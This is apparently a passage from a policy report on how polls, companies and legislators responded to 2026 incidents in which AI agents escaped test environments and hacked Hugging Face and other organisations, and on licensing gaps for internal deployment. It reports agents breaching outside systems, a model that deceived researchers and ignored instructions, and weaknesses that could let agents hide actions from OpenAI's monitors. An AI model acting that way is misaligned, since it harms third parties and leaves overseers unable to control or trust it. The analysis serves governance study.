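Opinion in Japan moved further and took much longer to recover. WIN-Gallup International, a separate polling group, surveyed about 34,000 people in 47 countries within a month of the tsunami. Support for nuclear energy fell from 57% to 49% across all countries and from 62% to 39% in Japan, although the earlier figures rely on respondents' memories of their views before the tsunami. Polls by the *Asahi Shimbun* did not find a majority of Japanese in favour of restarting reactors until February 2023.

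Mobilization was only slightly slower than the shift in polled opinion. About 65,000 people marched in Washington on 6 May 1979, 39 days after the accident at Three Mile Island, and nearly 200,000 rallied in New York that September. They could join an existing anti-nuclear movement, whose local groups had been occupying building sites for years. Germany also had an established anti-nuclear movement when its government ordered old reactors to close within a week of the Fukushima accident.

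### AI before and after ChatGPT

The best series covering ChatGPT's release comes from Pew Research Center (2025). In November 2021, 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In mid-December 2022, two weeks after the release, the figure was 38%. It reached 52% by early August 2023 and was still 50% in June 2025. The first three surveys had more than 10,000 respondents each and the last about 5,000, so sampling error cannot explain the rise.

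Concern rose by 14 points in less than eight months and then stayed up for two years. The rise came without a triggering accident, as millions of people tried the product and well-known researchers warned publicly about where it might lead.

Worry about extinction, by contrast, fell after April 2023. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. At that point, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development had been in the news for less than two weeks. By November 2023 the figure was 43% in a YouGov sample of 1,989. A year later it was 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs. This looks like the fading interest that Downs described, though differences in sample size and survey format make the exact size of the fall uncertain.

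The worry came back mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. A split like this makes the effect of public opinion on policy depend more on which party is in power.

Expectations about AI's effect on society also got worse without any one event to explain it. In December 2024, 35% of Americans expected a positive effect and 34% a negative one. A few months later the figures were 30% and 40%, according to YouGov. In March 2026 they were 16% and 47%, with another 27% expecting equal amounts of both (YouGov, 2026). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), published by Gallup in September, reported that the share of American workers who worry that technology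 could make their jobs obsolete also rose, by seven points in a year to 27%.

### Before and after the Hugging Face disclosure

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) happens to provide an excellent baseline. It reports a survey of 1,320 adults that ended on 19 July, and an earlier one of 1,330 adults in February and March with many of the same questions. In the earlier survey, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A third round of the same questions would give the cleanest measure of what changed.

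For now, the comparison has to rely on polls taken further apart, and in two of the three cases below, the polls come from different pollsters who asked different questions.

| View | Before 21 July 2026 | After | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | About the same as in September (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) | Yes |
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (AP-NORC, October) | No |
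| AI companies should face independent safety checks | 89% (Verasight, July) | 86% (Quinnipiac, September) | No |

None of the three rows shows a jump. The first row is the most reliable. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the September result as little changed from March. The second row combines figures from YouGov (2026) and Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), and the apparent fall may be due entirely to their different methods.

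This is partly because support for some safeguards was already so high that it had little room to rise. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published eight days before the disclosure, found that 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. An incident could still make supporters care more, but most of these polls did not measure that.

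Other polls did record growing worry in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey from 18 to 21 September. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half said slowing AI development would be good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

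These polls came about two months after the disclosure, though, in a month when a series of public warnings about AI had been in the news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* follows up on those warnings. The incident may have prompted some of the warnings or made people take them more seriously, but the polls cannot separate its effect from theirs. At most they suggest that attitudes moved over weeks rather than overnight.

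In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of people were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and only 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Still, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a news story because the researchers decide who reads it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read about AI's potential for catastrophe, and others read about present harms such as bias or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried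 about present harms. Reading a headline is a weaker experience than living through an incident, however, and participants answered straight away, so the experiment did not measure how long the worry lasted.

### Elections and the calendar

The midterm elections on 3 November came 105 days after the OpenAI disclosure. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and commentators have disagreed about how much AI contributed. Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, presented the results as a revolt against the AI industry. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) told clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that AI was a newly prominent issue but one of many factors. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for the newsletter Transformer, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

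The polls also seem to contradict each other. Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (cited in Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

Both can be true, because someone who votes mainly on the cost of living can also count AI as a major factor, especially if the question includes data centres and they blame the centres for high electricity bills. Ranking questions are more useful for judging salience than rating questions, which let people call everything important, since legislators also have to choose what to spend their time on. A few days before the election, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities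 were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Hashim's reading therefore fits the evidence better than Curi's.

Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests in which voters decided directly. Gage counts $72.3 million from political groups focused on AI, including $44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Two of the populist groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, although some may have lost anyway in such a one-sided year.

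Neighbours can see and hear a data centre, which makes it much easier to organise against than a training run. According to WilmerHale, candidates campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters who care about these issues have not necessarily asked for anything that would restrain AI research inside a company.

Winning an election also does not bring power immediately. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, 166 days after the disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) explains that incoming committee chairs can already send letters but cannot issue subpoenas until their committees have organised and adopted rules. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, are keeping a list of the investigations that members have promised, which includes AI companies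 alongside chip exports, surveillance, Elon Musk's businesses and the media regulator. Hashim expects a strong AI law in the first few months of 2027. A law passed at the end of March would come 36 weeks after the disclosure, not counting the time needed to enforce it.

In the worked example, the point of no return came 26 weeks after the first sign. If the first sign had appeared on 21 July, the new Congress would have convened a little over two weeks before that point.

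Even that timing was lucky. A new Congress takes its seats every two years, about two months after the election. The wait for a new Congress is therefore about two months if an event happens just before an election and 26 months if it happens just after. The average is 14 months, which is most of the 17 months between full automation and a tenfold pace in the growth model. A sitting Congress can respond sooner, as it did in 2001 and 2008. Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced their liability bill about ten weeks after the disclosure, but it is still not law.

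### When the public has nothing to see

Polls show that attitudes can move within days, so they do not support the idea that the public is always too slow for a fast takeoff. The more serious problem is that people may have nothing to react to. A takeoff inside a company would not meet several parts of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since it might be gradual from week to week, do no visible harm at first and stay unknown to outsiders. Even the Hugging Face breach, which had an outside victim, became a public issue only after somebody disclosed it.

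The usual reply is that public opinion matters before a crisis. In 1961, the political scientist V. O. Key wrote about "latent opinion", the views voters might form if a politician gave them cause. Officials try to anticipate these views, so latent opinion can restrain them even without protests or a vote. On this view, the slow hardening of attitudes toward AI since 2022 matters more than the reaction to any single incident, because it changes what officials and companies think the public will tolerate.

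Hashim expects AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation, partly because they are preparing for a possible Democratic president after 2028, and expects some Republicans to feel freer to vote against President Trump. Distrust may make it harder for a company to ask for patience in an emergency, since 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

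Public pressure can also make companies more guarded. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. A company that follows this advice may promise and disclose less, just when the public depends on it to learn what is happening inside.

Latent opinion also influences only people who expect to face it later. An official who wants to win an election in November 2028 has reason to care what voters will think by then, but an executive who believes OpenAI will meet its March 2028 target for an automated researcher might expect the most important decisions to be made before anyone votes.

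## The 2026 AI agent incidents and the response to them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 of them took part in the breach (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also said that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests.

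These incidents provide real dates for steps where the worked example used invented numbers. No takeoff was under way, though, and the harm was small. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the Hugging Face breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. Legislators would probably move faster after a disaster, so the time they took in 2026 is a weak guide to how quickly they would act then. The times for detection and disclosure are more useful, because a takeoff inside a company might also do no visible harm at first.

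### From break-in to public explanation

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, takes the dates of the attack from OpenAI's own investigation. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got into its systems. It suspected an AI agent but did not know whose. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

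The public therefore had an explanation 13 days after the main attack began. The worked example allowed 13 weeks for detection, disclosure and attribution together. That looks far too long compared with the Hugging Face case, but about right compared with two other cases in Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*.

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the public learned of the developer's role | Days between | Who brought it out |
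|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 8–13 July | 21 July | 8–13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Google's model hacks three companies | May | 18 September | 110–140 | A newspaper, by asking Google |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet during training | 20 September | 25 September | 5 | OpenAI |

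Hugging Face noticed the intruder and went public three days before OpenAI's own tool raised an alert. Otherwise, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the intrusion or disclose it. In the Australian case, the 98 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it took to tell anyone. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about how long the company took to reveal it, and announced it himself after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

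One disclosure seems to have led to others. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 past test runs and reported three break-ins on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Meta reported one on 5 August. Irregular, the security startup that had run Meta's test, blamed a test-environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular had also run Google's tests, but Google did not confirm its break-ins until seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

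OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Booth explains that new laws in California and New York require reports only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The intervals in the table therefore partly reflect how soon companies chose to disclose incidents. They also make disclosure look faster than it is, because the table cannot include incidents that are still secret. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim warned that many incidents may never become public. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. News reports have named only a few of these organisations.

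There were recognisable signs before 21 July. The activity that led to the breach began in May, and OpenAI has admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". In April, Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was using internally had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed one of its researchers.

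A delay like the Australian one would use up most of the time available in a fast takeoff. In the growth model, once the pace of progress has risen fivefold, about 17 weeks remain before the model diverges. If an incident at that point stayed secret for 14 weeks, three weeks would be left, but the agency in the worked example needs five to decide on and enforce a halt. At ten times the starting pace, only eight weeks remain, so with the same delay the public would hear of an incident after the model had diverged.

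### The escape on 20 September

Before the breach, OpenAI did not monitor every test in which its models could use tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company has since extended its monitoring. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

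On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot service. According to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff began a review three minutes later and ended the run after two and a half hours. In July, OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to realise that its agents were involved.

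That is a very large improvement in two months, but the two cases differ. The September escape involved one agent, and OpenAI considered it less severe than earlier incidents. The times also come from OpenAI itself. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI's rule called for a pause about two hours sooner. A delay that long can matter, since in July, according to METR, hundreds of agents were taking data from Hugging Face within hours of one finding a way in.

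Agents may also learn to avoid the monitors. Reuters reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

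A bigger problem for governments is that the monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and an AI system that designs its own successor at the staff's request does none of these things. A developer could detect every escape within minutes and still raise no alarm about a takeoff, unless it also tracked how much of its research was done by AI.

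### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research that let its most advanced models execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored limited code execution "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the other work case by case.

On 18 August, four weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Fortune (2026) links the pause to the July incident and adds that the agents had hacked four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI also cited early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework, so the pause was only partly a reaction to the breach. In ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training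 after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Altman says that the whole field will have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 26 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Reuters attributes the pause to a model that got onto the internet in September, apparently in the escape of 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

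Training resumed on 1 October, five days later. In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It also barred internet access. These were substantive changes, but OpenAI alone decided when it was confident enough to resume. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements could have thought training was still paused.

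OpenAI continued to release stronger models in the ten weeks after it disclosed a loss of control. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, between the two pauses, and that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed later that month. The older GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the July breach.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Gangwar calls this a cancellation, while Ortutay calls it a delay. OpenAI acted before the model had harmed any outsider, which makes this closer to ex ante governance than to a reaction. However, a developer can still use a model internally after halting its release.

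### What governments and courts did

Ten weeks of hearings, letters and lawsuits produced nothing that legally bound OpenAI.

| Response | Date (2026) | Days after 21 July | Did it bind OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House monitors the incident; off-switch bill reported | 23 July | 2 | No |
| Senator Hawley opens an inquiry | 9 September | 50 | No |
| OpenAI pauses training again | 26 September | 67 | Only by its own choice |
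| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra's release | 28 September | 69 | Only by its own choice |
| LASST sues OpenAI | 29 September | 70 | Not unless it wins an order |
| Senate subcommittee hearing | 30 September | 71 | No |
| Outline of a SAFE AI Act | 19 November | 121 | No |
| New federal law | None by 5 December | More than 137 | – |

The first official reaction was quick, but it was only monitoring, which commits nobody to action. Revell (2026) reported it two days after the disclosure, in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. The off-switch bill also made news early and then stalled. Lawmakers were still working to introduce it on 10 August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Parekh (2026), summarising a *New York Times* investigation in *AI*, says Lieu filed a bill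 but could not get enough interest in it.

In the historical cases, legislators who acted fast usually had a draft ready. Congress had one this time too, a bipartisan bill on safety testing that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted in April, three months before the breach. By late September it had stalled along with dozens of others. The chairman of the responsible House committee said a vote on AI legislation would probably have to wait until 2027, and by early December Congress had enacted none of the bills. In the worked example, the decision on a new law takes 30 weeks. Counted from 21 July, that would be mid-February 2027, which may turn out to be slightly optimistic.

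Hawley's inquiry began 50 days after the disclosure. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that the senator accused OpenAI of withholding important details and asked for internal messages and technical records by 1 October. Hawley also invited Altman to testify at the hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined. Congress can compel testimony, but an invitation lets the company choose when to testify.

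LASST sued under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction that would bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. It asks for no damages, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't arise. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The injunction would forbid break-ins that the company says it never intended, so its main effect might be to attach penalties to any future break-in. LASST may also first have to show that it has the right to sue over the servers, which belonged to Hugging Face.

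Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, told the news site Tech Policy Press that existing state and federal laws may cover the breach. But he expected a lot of confusing case law and said clearer legislation would be better. Criminal statutes are a particular problem because they usually require proof that a person intended the act. Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability when an AI agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

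Slow procedure explains only part of the delay, because some of those in charge did not want to act. President Trump agreed with China's President Xi in late September to share information on AI dangers, but he also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". At the hearing, Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would gain if America slowed down. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted this, and asked why China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents run free. The 137 days therefore don't show how long the US government needs to respond. A president who saw the danger differently might have moved faster, and Trump might not have used an emergency power.

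### Slow lawmakers and quick companies

These dates lend support to the view that reactive governance cannot work in a fast takeoff. Four and a half months after an AI developer admitted losing control of hundreds of agents, Congress had passed nothing in response. Several of the incidents had stayed secret for over three months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, had also told the senators that leading developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, which would leave little time to respond.

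The companies' conduct supports the opposite view. OpenAI restricted its research immediately in July, ended the September run within hours and paused training within six days of the escape. In the worked example, an agency with the power to order a halt needed five weeks just to decide on one and enforce it. A developer controls the machines and needs no inspector or court order, so it can decide on a halt and carry it out in an afternoon. So public pressure on companies could work much faster than any law.

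It is hard to say how much of this was due to outside pressure. The July restrictions came before much pressure had built, and OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests. The September pause is the most likely to have been a response to pressure. OpenAI knew about the escape on 20 September but paused only after it had disclosed the escape and the activity on government websites, in a week when Albanese had publicly criticised the company. But its engineers may have needed those days to understand what had gone wrong.

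The pauses also set companies back less than pauses of the same length would in a takeoff. If progress were ten times faster, a five-day pause in training would lose 50 days of progress at today's rate, and a two-week pause would lose 20 weeks. A company willing to give up five days in 2026 might not be willing to give up the equivalent of 50 days to a rival close behind it.

Even so, the incidents were useful as warning shots, and Hobbhahn called them that at the hearing. They came before any takeoff, did little damage, and led OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses it might otherwise have discovered much later. This supports the view that society will get some warning. By December, governments had had several months' warning but had done little to create binding powers.

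Some precautions worked without anyone having to react. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told the senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system guided the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment, and it rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had already changed its default passwords. The speed of the attack made no difference to this defence, which is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

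The European Union had spent years on its AI Act, but it was unclear whether the act covered the breach, because it largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe. Parekh reports that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, met senior officials on 4 September to prepare a speech, and that AI dominated the agenda. The commissioners have since been asking what they can do, but had reached no conclusion by the end of the month. The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people.

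## What licensing laws and bills cover when capability grows inside a developer

No American law required OpenAI to get permission before the July test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. A licensing law, which requires a developer to get legal permission before it trains, uses or releases a system, would have changed that only if it covered internal tests. Licensing can work however fast a takeoff is, but it controls only the step that needs permission. If that step is release, a takeoff inside a company could finish before the company had to apply for a licence.

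### Four points at which a developer could need permission

| Permission needed before | What officials have to judge | What the developer can still do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A plan, usually measured in compute | Run small experiments and improve existing models |
| Continuing past a capability threshold | Test results from a partly or fully trained model | Anything that the tests rate below the threshold |
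| Internal deployment | A model that the company wants to put to work | Train and test the model |
| Release | A finished product and its safeguards | Use the model for any work inside the company |

A licence that applies earlier can prevent more, but officials know less when they decide whether to grant it, and before training they have no model to test. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, proposes that a regulator license developers before, during and after development, and prohibit autonomous self-improvement altogether.

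Officials can test the real product at release, but by then the company may have been using it for months. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. In the worked example, the first sign and the point of no return are also six months apart.

### Why a release licence misses the successor

Suppose model A designs model B, and model B designs model C, all inside one company. The company applies for a licence only when it wants to sell C. Officials test C, find it dangerous and refuse the licence. The company cannot sell C, but it can still use it to develop model D without breaking any rule. The drug law that kept thalidomide off the American market had a similar gap, because it covered sales but not trials.

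A refusal costs the company revenue, and a developer counting on sales to pay for its next data centre might have to slow down. But that pressure would take time to build, and the company could continue research on its existing chips.

American proposals have usually regulated models at release. A 2023 framework published by the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal would have made developers of advanced models register with an independent body and test their models before deployment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill of September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also ban developers who had not complied from deploying a system. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the bill defines "deploy"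 as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore never apply to a system that stayed inside the company. Officials could also request material only from companies they already knew to be covered, and they would have little reason to investigate a company whose system was purely internal.

On 12 June 2026, the federal government used export control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new model Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The Institute for Law & AI calls this a de facto licensing regime. The order took effect quickly because the powers already existed, but it allowed Anthropic's American researchers to keep using the model.

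### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted laws on the most capable ("frontier") models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December.

Kwon and Casper went through the Californian and New York texts section by section. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but they also have separate rules for large developers' internal use of frontier models. A large developer has to

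- publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight;
- review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company;
- send the state confidential summaries of its internal-use assessments, normally every quarter;
- state in its incident reports whether internal use was involved.

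California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California also protects certain employees who report risks. New York instead makes large developers register with the state and renew every two years, so officials at least know which companies to watch.

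These rules go further than most, but they don't require a developer to get permission before going ahead if it reviews its own assessment and finds the risk acceptable. Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear when a model under test becomes a model in use. The states receive summaries rather than test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for the states to check whether a summary is accurate.

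Quarterly reports are also slow relative to a takeoff. If a company reports every 13 weeks, a development that occurs at a random time will appear in a report six and a half weeks later on average. The duty to report in the worked example saved time only because it produced a report within a week. In the growth model, eight weeks remain after the pace has risen tenfold, and all of them could pass between two quarterly reports.

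Chan and colleagues also complain that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report. A company could comply fully without ever telling the state what share of its research was done by AI.

Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials material for better rules later. The law's defenders don't present it as a way to slow AI development. *Trust but Verify* lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address. SB 53's approach makes sense if there is time for a second round of legislation. If there isn't, the law will mainly help agencies that already have the power to act on what they learn.

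### Internal use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act may cover systems that a developer uses only internally. The act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use" in the Union. Kwon and Casper take this to cover internal deployment within the EU. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development, but they argue that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify. Pistillo tests the arguments on both sides and describes the question of whether the act covers internal deployment as open.

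The words "in the Union" matter because most leading developers do their research in the United States. If a system runs only in San Francisco, a regulator might have to argue that the act still covers it because its output is used in Europe.

General-purpose models have their own rules, which apply once a company places a model on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, a model should also count as being on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that automated research is such a process, and the Commission could respond that designing the next product is essential to selling it. The dispute could take years to settle in court.

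The code of practice that accompanies the act is more direct. Pistillo notes that it lists the capability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign must decide whether the risks are acceptable before proceeding with development or deployment. None of the release licences require such a check during development.

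However, the company carries out this check itself. It chooses its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and it judges whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Kwon and Casper add that detailed reports on a model's capabilities are due only when the company places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, European regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures, and a report if something goes seriously wrong.

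### Four texts pending in the United States

Several federal proposals would go further than the state laws. The table compares four of them as they stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Does it reach internal use? | Power to stop a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House, 2 December | Yes, through tests before internal deployment | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |
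| Senate negotiators' draft | Terms reported in September, without a text | Not in the reported terms | Block a release, subject to challenge in court |
| Senator Mark Kelly's framework | Policy outline, November | Yes, through examiners inside the company | Not specified |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Future of Life Institute proposal, 4 December | Apparently | Bans the most dangerous systems |

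The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could add stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The outline was a little narrower, calling for tests before release or "broad" internal use, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). A law that used "broad" would have the same problem as one that used "extensively", because a small team running millions of AI researchers could do a great deal with a model that few employees touched.

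It is also the first of these bills to address the speed of progress. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre (now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), could make companies set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

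They consider the start date the bill's biggest problem. If the act became law at the end of March 2027, which would be quick, the measures with an 18-month delay would begin at the end of September 2028, half a year after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Until then, the government would have to rely on the emergency power without the evaluators who are supposed to tell it when to act.

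The Senate draft's negotiators also want a duty of care. Stan reports that a company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court, and that the senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. The blocking power as reported applies to release, so a company could still use model C internally to develop model D. The duty of care might cover more, because companies would have to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products, but a court would enforce it mostly after the fact.

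Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from how the US government classifies nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers with full access to models and facilities, and would review safeguards while a developer was still building a model. They would not need a triggering event to begin a review, which is an advantage when capability rises gradually. The plan leaves open whether an examiner who found a problem could order work to stop.

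Less detail is available on the *AI Threat Prevention Act* of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The institute says the act requires independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems. The word "use" suggests that the act covers internal deployment.

Two rival bills rely more on private testers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which summarises the July version, says companies would have to publish how they make decisions about internal use. Like the state laws, that version would require companies to explain themselves but not to get permission.

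### A 90-day review and a model that lasts six weeks

Suppose a law requires a 90-day government review of each new model, and a developer produces a better model every six weeks. If the developer submits model 1 on day 0, it will have model 2 on day 42 and model 3 on day 84, before officials approve model 1 on day 90. An agency that can handle one review at a time would finish four a year, while the developer would produce nearly nine models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading developers. If all five worked at this rate, the agency would need to run about 11 reviews at once to keep up.

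A release licence would delay public access to each model by 90 days, while research inside the company would continue on its six-week cycle. The newest internal model would always be two generations ahead of anything officials had approved.

If internal deployment required a licence, the company could not use model 1 until day 90. If it needed model 1 to build model 2 and could do nothing useful while it waited, each cycle would take 132 days instead of 42, and the company would complete 2.8 generations a year instead of 8.7. In practice, staff and older approved models would keep working, so the delay would be smaller.

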